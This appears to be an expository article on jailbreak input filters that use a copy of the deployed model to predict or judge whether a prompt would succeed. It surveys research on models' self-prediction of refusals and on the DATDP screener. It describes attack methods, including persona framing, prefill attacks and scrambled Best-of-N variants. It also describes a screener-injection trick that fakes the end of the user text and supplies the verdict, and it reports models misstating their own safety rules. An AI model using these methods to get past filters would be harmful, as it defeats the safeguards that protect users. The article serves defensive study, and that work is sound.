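# Input filters that ask a copy of a model whether a prompt would jailbreak it

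## Jailbreaks, input filters and the question put to the copy

A large language model is a neural network that typically writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution that depends on the preceding text. Companies that build chatbots on these models first give them safety training, which teaches them to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and the developer trains the model toward the ones they prefer. Developers also train models on written refusals. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) presents a dataset of 262,000 prompts and answers for this purpose, pairing harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with compliant replies.

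A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce content that its safety training taught it to refuse. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a survey format in computer security), describe the attack as a transformation T. The attacker takes a harmful request P that the model would refuse and sends a disguised version, T(P), instead. The attack succeeds if a judge decides that the answer serves P. The judge does not see T(P), since the disguise may hide what the attacker wanted. Disguises include role-play, persuasion, translation into languages that safety training covers poorly, computer code, strings of characters found by automated search, and conversations that approach the harmful request over several turns.

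One family of defences uses a second copy of the chatbot's model to check each input before the chatbot answers. The checking copy has the same weights as the deployed model, which answers users, but it is a separate instance with its own instructions. The defence tries to determine from the copy whether the input would jailbreak the deployed model, and blocks the input if so.

### Why jailbreaks still work

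Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in another survey titled *SoK*, cite two reasons jailbreaks work, both from early work on hand-written jailbreaks. Some inputs are so unlike the safety training data that the model's refusal training does not generalize to them. Others make the safety objective conflict with another of the model's abilities, such as following detailed instructions. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes the general pattern as a failure of invariance, in which changing the wording of a request but not its harmful intent moves the output away from refusal.

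There is an obvious objection to asking a copy, then. If the deployed model falls for an input, an identical model may fall for it too. Research on the internals of these models answers part of the objection. As a model processes text, each layer produces a vector of numbers, its activations, for every token. Researchers can find a direction that corresponds to a concept by averaging the activations over prompts that show the concept (μ₊) and over prompts that do not (μ₋), then normalising the difference:

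v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in models' activations. Shifting activations along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful. Shifting them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place, so a copy asked to classify the prompt rather than answer it could still use the harmfulness signal.

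Some jailbreaks suppress the model's signal that a prompt is harmful. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined three kinds of successful attack on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. Persona framing suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. Rewriting the request with another language model turned the harmfulness signal negative while the refusal signal stayed active, yet the model complied. Disguising the request as code suppressed both signals, so the prompt looked much like a harmless one. Once the model had begun to answer, the harmfulness signal came back, strongly for persona framing and rewriting and moderately for code, but too late to stop the answer. A copy that only reads the prompt is therefore likely to catch some attacks and miss others, while a copy that starts to answer gives the filter more evidence.

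### Where the filter sits

Protective systems outside the model can act before the input reaches it, while it generates, or after it has produced an answer. An input filter is the first kind, so if it blocks a prompt, the user receives a stock refusal and the deployed model never runs. Familiar examples are guard classifiers, models trained specifically to label text as safe or unsafe, and perplexity filters, which block text to which a language model assigns low probability.

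*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off between filtering prompts and filtering outputs. A filter that reads only the prompt can block it before the model generates an answer, but it misses attacks whose harm becomes clear only in the response. In the paper's tests, the guard classifier LlamaGuard 2, reading prompts alone, detected 71.6% of the prompts that one automated attack had produced against Llama-3-70B. An output filter has more context, but the model must generate a full answer before the filter can block it.

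### Susceptibility and the decision rule

The susceptibility of the deployed model M to an input x is the probability that M gives a harmful answer to x:

s(x) = Pr[R is harmful], where R is an answer sampled from M(x)

Wang and colleagues define the attacker's goal as a search for the prompt that makes this kind of probability as large as possible. The filter has to estimate the same quantity for a prompt that somebody else wrote. With ŝ(x) for the estimate and t for a threshold that the operator chooses, the rule is:

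block x if ŝ(x) > t

A lower t stops more attacks and also more harmless inputs.

s(x) is a probability rather than a yes or no because the model samples its answers, so the same input can draw a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a model from 2023. In single attempts, it gave no answer that any of their three automated judges counted as harmful. When they sampled 100 answers to each unchanged request, the judge that was strictest on this test counted at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests. Half may be too high, because some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, and a single mistaken verdict among the hundred is enough to count as a success. Still, a single refusal is weak evidence that s(x) is zero.

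Repeated attempts matter for the choice of t. If an input succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in K attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01 and K = 90, this is about 60%. Even with a threshold of 1%, an attacker who can resend an input that passes the filter will probably get through within a hundred tries.

Susceptibility also depends on the model's setup. A new system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or further training can change s(x) for the same x, which is the main argument for consulting a copy of the deployed model rather than another model. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) instead uses "susceptibility" to mean a model's rate of failure over a large set of attacks, which is closer to an average of s(x) over that set.

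### Harm, manipulation and susceptibility

A filter can also ask whether a request is harmful or whether the text tries to manipulate the model, and people easily confuse these questions with whether the prompt would jailbreak the model. The dataset in *WildTeaming at Scale* combines both harmful and harmless content with both plain and jailbreak-style wording. The table uses a similar grid to show where the answers to the three questions differ, assuming the filter always answers its question correctly.

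| Input | Is the request harmful? | Does the text try to manipulate the model? | Would the input succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in plain words, which the model would refuse | Block | Pass | Pass |
| Harmful request in jailbreak wording, which would succeed | Block | Block | Block |
| Harmless question in jailbreak wording | Pass | Block | Pass |
| Ordinary question | Pass | Pass | Pass |

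The disagreement matters little for a plain harmful request, because the user gets a refusal from either the filter or the deployed model. An operator who distrusts the estimate of s(x) may well prefer to block the request.

Real users lose out when a filter blocks a harmless question because it is worded like a jailbreak. One example from the dataset asks why left-handed people might face bias at work, but uses coded language and tells the model to disregard its earlier rules. Detectors meant to look for harm often react to such wording. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a detector that flagged 78% of harmless requests in a jailbreak wrapper, and none once its training included such examples. In *Reflect-Guard* (2026), a guard made 108 more false alarms than its baseline, all on harmless prompts that looked adversarial, including a story about a hacking competition.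 The deployed model can make the same mistake. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model refused harmless prompts of this type 17.5% of the time.

A prompt's wording does not always match its outcome as neatly as in the table. Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, gave harmful answers to 12 of the 50 plain requests in the main benchmark of Nguyen and colleagues, according to the same judge that found successes for half the requests to Llama 2. A filter that looks for manipulation would have passed all 12. Conversely, most jailbreak attempts fail. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) generated 795,000 variants of harmful requests by scrambling words, changing capitals and adding character noise, and 26,946 of them, about 3.4%, succeeded against Llama-3-8B-instruct.

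According to its model card, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* classifier detects only attempts to override what a developer or user has told the model to do. The label depends on whether the prompt attempts this manipulation, not on how harmful the request is or how likely the attack is to work.

### Four ways to estimate susceptibility

In a forecast, the model predicts its own behaviour before it responds. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked models whether they would refuse a request, then sent the request in a fresh context. In a verdict, the checking copy says whether the input is harmful or manipulative, as in the system of Armstrong and colleagues, which develops a prompt-evaluator proposal from 2022. In a trial run, the filter sends the input to a disposable model and inspects the output. Cai and colleagues do this with small models that take little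 compute, instead of a full copy. The last method reads the model's internal activations. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained simple classifiers on a model's activations for the input alone to predict, among other things, whether the model would comply or refuse.

Most published "self-defence" systems ask the model whether a prompt is harmful or manipulative, not "would this work on you?" Armstrong and colleagues' instructions are typical in asking their evaluator whether a prompt contains anything dangerous to answer or anything meant to trick or jailbreak a model. With Llama-3-8B-instruct as evaluator, their system blocked 99.8% of 1,000 prompts that had jailbroken that same model and 100% of 1,000 prompts that had failed to. This is close to perfect for blocking harmful requests, at least on attacks prepared without the defence in mind, but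 useless for estimating susceptibility, s(x), because the evaluator almost always gives the same answer whether or not a prompt works.

A model that correctly predicts "I will not refuse" may be about to answer an ordinary question or comply with a jailbreak, and s(x) is near zero in the first case and high in the second. A filter therefore needs a judgement of harm as well as a prediction of refusal. Gondil's protocol collected a harm rating from 1 to 5 with each prediction. Activation classifiers that predict only compliance or refusal also need a harm judgement.

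### Measures and threat models

An attack on a system with an input filter succeeds only if the filter allows the input and the deployed model then gives a harmful answer. The system's attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which both happen. Multiplying the two separate failure rates gives this figure only if the failures are independent. Suppose an attack works on 40% of requests against the model alone, and the filter allows 10% of the attack prompts. The system's rate is 4% if the failures are independent, 10% if every prompt the filter allows also works on the model, and zero if none does.

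The measured attack success rate also depends on the judge and on the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues tested three open models with attacks that translate requests into low-resource languages. The success rate was 96.0% when the judge only checked that the answer contained no refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. In many of the supposed successes on Vicuna, the model had translated the request back into English.

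The true positive rate is the share of attack inputs that a filter blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. Moving t to block more attacks also blocks more harmless inputs, so a true positive rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate. Meta reports that its 22-million-parameter classifier catches 88.7% of attacks when it blocks 1% of harmless prompts, and that the previous version caught 21.2% at the same false positive rate. Even 1% is a lot for a service with many users, since the filter would block 10,000 of every million harmless inputs.

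The choice of harmless test inputs matters as much. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by filling in masked positions, tested two defences that caused refusals on fewer than 1% of ordinary reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks. On safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, the same defences raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points over the undefended model.

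Threat models describe what an attacker can see and do. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the responses, but can try again after a refusal or practise on another model. A white-box attacker has the weights and can optimise a prompt directly using gradients, which show how small changes to the input alter the model's output. Defenders' options also depend on their access, since anyone who can call a model can ask it for a verdict, but reading its activations requires access to its internals.

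A static test uses attacks prepared without the defence in mind. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs or optimises the attack against it. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) assumes a strong adaptive attacker who has the detector and the model's parameters and gradients, and who optimises a single prompt to both jailbreak the model and evade detection. Good results in a static test are weak evidence that a defence would stop such an attacker. Using a copy of the model as the filter makes the white-box case harder for the defender, because an attacker with the deployed model's weights also has the filter's weights and lacks only the copy's instructions and the threshold.

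## How well models predict their own refusals

A filter that relies on forecasts needs a model that can predict its own refusals. Gondil tested this on four models released in 2024 and 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5, then received the request in a fresh context. An automated classifier labelled the response as full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and the main analysis counted partial refusals as refusals.

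The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics, including weapons, fraud and self-harm, at five levels from safe educational questions to clearly harmful demands. Adding two paraphrases of each request gives 900 datapoints per model, or 3,600 for four models. The paper reports 3,754 and does not explain the difference. Gondil tested only plain requests, not jailbreaks, so the results below show how well models predict their refusals when the prompt is not designed to prevent them.

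### Sensitivity and bias

Accuracy can hide two quite different faults. A model may be unable to tell the requests it will refuse from those it will answer, or it may tell them apart well but predict refusal too readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two. Let H be the hit rate, the share of refused requests for which the model had predicted refusal. Let F be the false alarm rate, the share of answered requests for which it had also predicted refusal. Then:

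d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is zero for a model that guesses and rises as its predictions better separate the prompts it refuses from those it complies with. Bias, c, is negative if the model leans toward predicting refusal and positive if it leans toward predicting compliance.

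Suppose a model refuses 100 requests and answers another 100. It predicts refusal for 90 of the requests it refuses and 20 of those it answers, so its hit rate H is 0.9 and its false-alarm rate F is 0.2. Its sensitivity d′ is then 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12, its criterion c is −0.22, and its accuracy is 85%. A second model also refuses 100 and answers 100, but predicts refusal for 98 of the requests it refuses and 47 of those it answers. Its d′ is almost the same, at 2.13, but its c is −0.99 and its accuracy is only 75.5%.

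Llama 3.1 405B resembles the second model. Its sensitivity was slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but it predicted refusal so often that its accuracy was the lowest of the four.

| Model | Accuracy | d′ | c | Calibration error | Accuracy at confidence 5 (share of predictions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | +0.33 | 0.017 | 98.3% (85.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 | 0.048 | 96.4% (65.2%) |
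| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | +0.18 | 0.095 | 89.8% (87.0%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 | 0.216 | 76.3% (79.1%) |

The calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. The gap is small for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an operator could act on its confident predictions, which would cover 85% of requests at 98.3% accuracy, and send the rest to a human or another check. The published figures imply an accuracy of about 80% on the remaining 15%. The same policy would help very little with GPT-5.2, which made 80% of its errors at the highest confidence. Llama was less accurate when most confident than it was overall.

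These figures also depend on what counts as a refusal. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%, because the model often declines part of a request and helps with the rest. A filter would have to detect whether that help was harmful, which neither definition of refusal measures.

### Near the refusal boundary

Gondil sorted requests by how often each model refused them across wordings. All four models predicted their own behavior less accurately on requests they refused only some of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right about 98.8% of the requests it consistently answered and 96.5% of those it consistently refused, but only 78% to 79% of those in between. GPT-5.2's accuracy on these in-between requests fell to between 66% and 69%, and its d′ dropped from 1.78 on requests it consistently answered to 0.51 on those it usually answered.

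Part of this drop comes from the study's design. Each request has three wordings, so its measured refusal rate can normally be only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. When a model refuses some wordings of a request but not others, a forecaster that makes the same prediction for all three can be right at most two times in three. GPT-5.2 scored about that, so near the boundary its forecasts carried little information about which wording it would refuse. The Claude models did somewhat better. These borderline results matter most for a jailbreak filter because so many jailbreaks are reworded requests.

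Three wordings of a request can hardly produce a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, so the near-absence of such rates is weak evidence for Gondil's conclusion that models rarely waver. Sampling many responses to each wording would give a better estimate of susceptibility.

Errors were most common on requests that Gondil had labelled "likely harmful", one step below the clearly harmful ones. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted its response to 20.7% of these, compared with 9.0% of the requests labelled "borderline". The borderline requests were easy to predict because models almost never refused them (0.3% of the time), whereas they refused 57% of the likely harmful ones. In most of the errors, the model predicted that it would refuse but then complied, and a high harm rating was the best predictor of an error. The models seem to have recognised the harm but overestimated how much it would affect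 their behaviour.

### Which errors let attacks through

When the checking copy predicts a refusal, the filter can let the input through on the grounds that the deployed model will refuse it anyway. Under this rule, which follows from the definition of susceptibility, the filter blocks only inputs that the copy rates as harmful and predicts the model will answer. Alternatively, the filter can treat the predicted refusal as a sign of harm and block the input. The table shows what happens to a harmful input under each rule, assuming the copy correctly rates it as harmful.

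| Forecast | What the deployed model would do | Pass if refusal is expected | Block if refusal is expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | Model refuses | Filter blocks |
| Refuse | Comply | **Harmful answer** | Filter blocks |
| Comply | Refuse | Filter blocks | Model refuses |
| Comply | Comply | Filter blocks | **Harmful answer** |

Under the passing rule, the dangerous error is predicting refusal and then complying. Claude Sonnet 4 made 60 of these errors and only 3 of the opposite kind. Its published d′ and c imply that it predicted refusal a little under 300 times, so about one in five of those predictions was wrong. Some of the 60 responses may have been harmless, since some of the requests were fairly mild. But an operator who passed every request that Claude Sonnet 4 expected to refuse would have had little protection on the requests that needed it. GPT-5.2's errors were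 more balanced, with 45 wrong predictions of refusal and 55 of compliance.

Under the blocking rule, the same 60 errors only make the filter too strict, and blocking is desirable when the request was harmful. Over-blocking can still be a problem. Llama 3.1 405B mispredicted its response to nearly a third of the requests it consistently answered, and its strong bias suggests that most of these errors were false predictions of refusal.

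The last row of the table shows a worse problem with the blocking rule. If a jailbreak would work and the copy correctly predicts this, the filter lets the prompt through, so more accurate self-prediction makes the filter weaker against jailbreaks. The filter blocks an otherwise successful jailbreak only when the copy wrongly predicts that it would refuse, and the operator is then using that prediction as an indirect judgement of harm.

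The passing rule works better when models forecast their responses accurately, but the forecasts must be accurate for successful jailbreaks, where a model answers a harmful request. The closest cases in Gondil's data are the probably harmful requests that models answered, and many of the forecasting errors were on those requests.

### Does a copy know more than another model would?

Gondil did not test whether another model could have made the same forecasts. Anyone who knows roughly how chatbots behave could guess that a model will refuse to help build a bomb and will answer a history question. If the forecasts rely on such general knowledge, a filter gains little by asking a copy of the deployed model rather than another model.

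In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested how well models predict their own behaviour. They fine-tuned a model, M1, to answer questions about how it would respond to a given prompt, such as what the second character of its response would be or whether it would choose the short-term option. They then fine-tuned a different model, M2, to predict M1's behaviour from the same number of examples. If M1 predicts its own behaviour on new tasks more accurately than M2 predicts M1's, then M1 appears to have some access to its own tendencies that the examples do not provide, which the researchers called introspection.

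Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time after training on examples of it. GPT-4o scored 49.4% when predicting itself, while Llama scored 36.6% when predicting GPT-4o. With more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour with additional training that included no questions about itself. Its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

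The advantage had limits that matter for a filter. Before the special training, models predicted their own behavior about as well as always guessing the most common response would. Even after it, they failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may internally simulate the first words of its response, which would explain why it fails on long ones. A refusal often shows in the first few words, so it may be one of the easier things to predict, but whether an answer is harmful can depend on the rest of the text.

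The advantage also disappeared in the experiment closest to a jailbreak. Llama predicted whether it would abandon an answer when a user pushed back with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy. Binder and colleagues also point out that anyone who wants to know what a model would do on a prompt can run the model on it instead of asking it to predict.

### Doubts and replies since 2024

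Some researchers dispute that the advantage shows introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the objection that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. On this view, M1 predicts itself better because of this similarity, without any special access to its own workings. This is a serious objection to the claim about introspection, but it hardly matters for a filter. The filter uses an identical copy of the deployed model, so the operator gets the benefit whatever its cause.

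Models may have no advantage in predicting themselves. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) asked models about sentences without training them for the task. According to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models' judgements of whether a sentence was grammatical tracked their own probabilities no better than other models' probabilities. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison between a model predicting itself (M1) and another model trained on its behaviour (M2), using claims about how two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, would behave. M2 did just as well as M1.

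*Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, a research report on the forum LessWrong, tests self-prediction without asking models to describe themselves. In its "Second Chance Game", the researchers showed a model a multiple-choice question it had answered earlier, told it that its answer was wrong and asked for a different one. They did not show the old answer, so the model could reliably avoid repeating it only by working out what it would have said. Several models changed their answers more often in this game than when they were told only that the old answer had been lost. GPT-4.1, from 2025, gave the clearest evidence of self-prediction, but even the best models changed their answers only about a quarter as often as they should have.

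Some results are positive. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) introduced Introspect-Bench, which tests whether models, without fine-tuning, predict themselves better than other models predict them. The models have to name a particular word in their coming response, predict which side they would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it, work out which version of a question produced a response, and write clues from which a fresh copy can guess a secret word. On average, models did better on themselves than other models did on them (p = 0.021). However, none of the four tasks involves refusal, and nearly every model scored above 90% on the clue task, so that task barely distinguishes between them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations from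 different models did, even when those models were stronger.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) includes tasks closer to a filter's question, which ask whether an edit to a prompt would make the model refuse or stop refusing. It scores each model by how far it beats a simple rule, such as always giving the most common answer, on a scale where 0 means no better and 1 is the maximum. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 0.147 across all tasks, which also covered mathematics, coding and fairness.

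In one failed forecast from that study, Claude Opus 4.7 was asked which of three additions to a question about bodybuilding substances was most likely to change whether it refused. It chose an instruction to assume the worst about the user. In five samples, that instruction never produced a refusal, while a request for a particular output format produced one. One refusal in five is weak evidence, but the model clearly based its forecast on what ought to cause a refusal. Zeng and colleagues found that, after training, models had no consistent advantage in explaining themselves, and that a stronger model could explain Llama better than Llama could.

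Blandfort and Pawar (2026) report the most negative results, in *Strangers to Themselves*. They asked models to estimate how often they would show certain behaviours under various conditions, including lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when challenged. They tested nine models, the newest of which included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and ran three of the nine both with and without step-by-step reasoning, making twelve configurations. When models saw only a description of the situation, their estimates had almost no correlation with their actual behaviour (r = 0.04). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The average of other models' estimates about themselves had a higher correlation, at 0.35.

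These rates cover many situations, whereas a filter asks about one prompt at a time. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may represent its response to a single prompt internally even if it has no record of its general habits. More worryingly for a filter, they also found that on behaviours where a high rate is harmful, models gave estimates 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, for themselves than for AI agents in general. If that bias carries over to individual prompts, the copy will tend to predict refusal where the deployed model complies, which is the dangerous error under the passing rule. Claude Sonnet 4 fits this pattern, with 60 such errors against 3 of the opposite kind, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned slightly the other way.

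The evidence that a copy predicts a model's refusals better than an unrelated model is mixed, and none of it comes from refusals during jailbreak attempts. An operator who chose a copy over a stronger unrelated model for this job would be relying on an advantage that has not been established.

### Stated rules and actual behaviour

A filter could instead ask a model for its safety rules once and enforce them on every input. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) tested how well such rules describe a model's behaviour. Mittal asked four models from 2024 or 2025 (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini) when they would refuse requests in each of 45 categories, when they would comply and whether the framing of a request made a difference. Mittal then turned their answers into rules that predict whether a model will refuse or comply with each test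 prompt. The consistency score for a category is the share of testable prompts on which the model did what its rule predicted.

The average score was 0.80 for o4-mini, 0.55 for GPT-4.1, 0.29 for DeepSeek and 0.25 for Llama. The o4-mini score leaves out 13 categories for which the model gave no usable rule, sometimes because it refused to discuss its policy. For every model, most violations (64% to 87%) were answers to requests it had said it would always refuse. DeepSeek, for instance, said it would always refuse religious proselytizing, then wrote a post promoting Hinduism. In a case like that, the behaviour seems reasonable and the stated rule is the mistake, so a filter that enforced the rule would block harmless requests. Mittal acknowledges that the structured questions may have pushed models to state firmer rules than they otherwise would.

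When Mittal changed the language, spelling or dialect of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell by 19 percentage points for o4-mini, 52 for DeepSeek, and amounts in between for the other two models. These reworded prompts make up about three quarters of the test, so they account for much of the low consistency. The drop may be somewhat exaggerated because the response classifier first looks for refusal phrases. The paper's examples of these phrases are in English, so the classifier could count a refusal in another language as compliance. Even so, a model's general promise to refuse a category of request is weak evidence of how it will respond to an unusual version of that request.

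### Self-reports during and after an attack

Nobody appears to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 that has models predict their responses to individual jailbreaks and scores the predictions for the jailbreaks that succeed. The closest studies examine how models describe themselves after an attack or after someone has altered their weights.

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, studied prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's response and the model continues it. They used 1,085 harmful prompts to attack ten open models from the Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Afterwards they asked each model whether it had intended its response. When the attack had changed whether the model refused, the models answered that the response was intended 25.3% of the time on average.

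A low rate of such claims is informative only if the model claims its normal responses. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim therefore subtract the claim rate after an attack from the claim rate without one. Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, 74.1 percentage points, but still claimed 12.7% of the responses the attack produced. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had little or no gap, and some claimed responses produced under attack more often than normal ones.

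A seemingly small change in the wording of the question could leave an operator with no useful signal. When the researchers asked instead whether anyone had tampered with the response, the three larger Qwen models almost always answered no, with or without an attack.

To find out where the signal comes from, the researchers also edited the weights of six models to remove the direction in their activations associated with refusal. The gap shrank to within 6 points of zero in all six. Removing random directions also reduced the gap in several models, usually by less, so refusal is probably not the only mechanism involved. But if a model detects an attack largely through the same mechanism that makes it refuse, a jailbreak that suppresses refusal may well suppress the warning too.

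Training the models to disown attacked responses widened the gap in every model with at least 8 billion parameters, but the improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering. The training also made most of the models more vulnerable to the original attack, with the largest increase, 28.6 percentage points, in Gemma-3-27B. An operator who trained the deployed model this way, to keep it identical to the checking copy, could therefore make it more vulnerable to attacks that get past the filter.

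All of this concerns reports made after the response, when the model can read what it wrote. Forecasting is likely to be harder because the model doesn't have that evidence. But the checking copy starts in a fresh context and has not begun to comply, which could make forecasting easier.

In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) changed the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to make them comply with harmful requests. The versions trained by reinforcement learning answered almost every harmful request, yet still rated the same requests as violations that a safe assistant should refuse. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap between judgement and behaviour in some ordinary jailbreaks. On those jailbreaks, a copy that bases its forecast on how harmful a request looks is likely to predict a refusal when the model would comply.

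## A second copy that judges the input

A copy that predicts its refusals from how harmful a request looks will often mispredict them, but it may still judge correctly whether the request is harmful. A verdict filter needs only that judgement, so it doesn't have the copy predict its own response.

### The 2022 proposal

Users found ways around ChatGPT's safety training on the day OpenAI released it. In December 2022 Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong, co-founders of the company Aligned AI, proposed that a separate language model screen every prompt before ChatGPT answered it. *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking* describes their test, in which ChatGPT itself did the screening.

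The instructions told ChatGPT to act as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, and said that malicious hackers had written some of the prompts. For each prompt, ChatGPT had to answer yes or no to whether it should be sent to a superintelligent chatbot, then explain why. It rejected a poem about burglary, a story whose plot called for a drug recipe, and several role-plays about scheming AIs. It allowed a question about the time in a city and a version of one role-play from which the authors had removed every hint of misbehaviour. It also rejected a request to imitate a Linux terminal, partly because it took a formatting instruction for a hacker's trick. The post calls that answer "surprisingly good", but the request asks for nothing harmful, so a filter that estimated susceptibility to jailbreaks should arguably have allowed it.

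Gorman and Armstrong estimated a 95% chance that somebody would break this exact version within a week. They estimated a 70% chance that variants would be of some use for the safety of AI systems short of superintelligence, and a 40% chance for superintelligent ones.

Readers soon posted attacks in the comments. Most exploited the screener's receiving its instructions and the user's prompt as one piece of text. A prompt could imitate the end of the quoted material and then supply the screener's answer, as in SQL injection. The screener passed one prompt that ChatGPT then answered harmlessly, so the verdict was arguably correct. Another prompt passed and did produce violent text, although it could not make the model answer a question of the attacker's choosing. The post suggests marking the start and end of the user's text with a random sequence, or retraining the model to distinguish instructions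 from user text.

Another commenter objected that the screener was just stricter, and that OpenAI could have achieved the same effect by changing its own filter's threshold. Someone else replied that this would be true only if the two filters differed only in strictness. Comparing them at the same false positive rate could settle the disagreement, but the post included too few harmless prompts to do that.

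### Repeated verdicts

In 2025, Gorman, Armstrong and two co-authors returned to the idea with a system called DATDP (Defense Against the Dark Prompts). They dropped the persona and had the model reason before giving its verdict, since an explanation that follows a yes or no can only justify a decision already made. The instructions are now in the system prompt, and the user's text follows separately between two markers.

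The filter asks the same question N times, because a model that samples its answers may change its mind. Armstrong and colleagues used N = 25 for Llama-3-8B-instruct, whose verdicts varied a good deal, and N = 5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more consistent model from 2024. Each "yes" (the prompt is dangerous or manipulative) adds 2 to a score and each "no" subtracts 1. The filter ignores answers that end in neither word. If k of the N verdicts are "yes", the score is

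S = 2k − (N − k) = 3k − N

The filter blocks the prompt if S is positive, which happens when k/N is greater than 1/3. That means at least two "yes" verdicts out of five, or nine out of 25. The paper does not specify what happens when S is exactly zero. S cannot be zero with five or 25 valid answers, but it could be if the filter discarded one of the 25 and eight of the remaining 24 were "yes".

Let q be the probability that the copy outputs "yes" for a given prompt on a single query. The samples are independent, so k follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of a block is the probability that k exceeds N/3.

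| Chance of "yes" on one query (q) | Blocked with N = 5 | Blocked with N = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26.3% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 81.3% | 94.6% |

Asking the copy repeatedly makes the filter more likely to flag a prompt if q is above one third, and less likely if q is below it. For a harmless prompt that draws an occasional "yes", this cuts the false alarm rate from 26% to under 5%. But if a jailbreak fools the copy four times in five, repetition makes the filter more likely to miss it, because asking again removes random variation in the copy's verdicts without correcting its consistent mistakes.

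### What DATDP blocked

Armstrong and colleagues tested the filter on Best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack that sends many randomly scrambled versions of a harmful request until one works. All their attack prompts came from the same 159 harmful requests or variants of them.

| Test set | Prompts | Blocked by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Blocked by Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, unaltered | 159 | 100% | 98.7% |
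| Published jailbreaks of several leading models | 1,045 | 100% | 100% |
| Variants that jailbroke Llama-3-8B | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Variants that failed against Llama-3-8B | 1,000 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Random variants, unsorted | 1,590 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Normal prompts | 250 | 0% | 0.4% |

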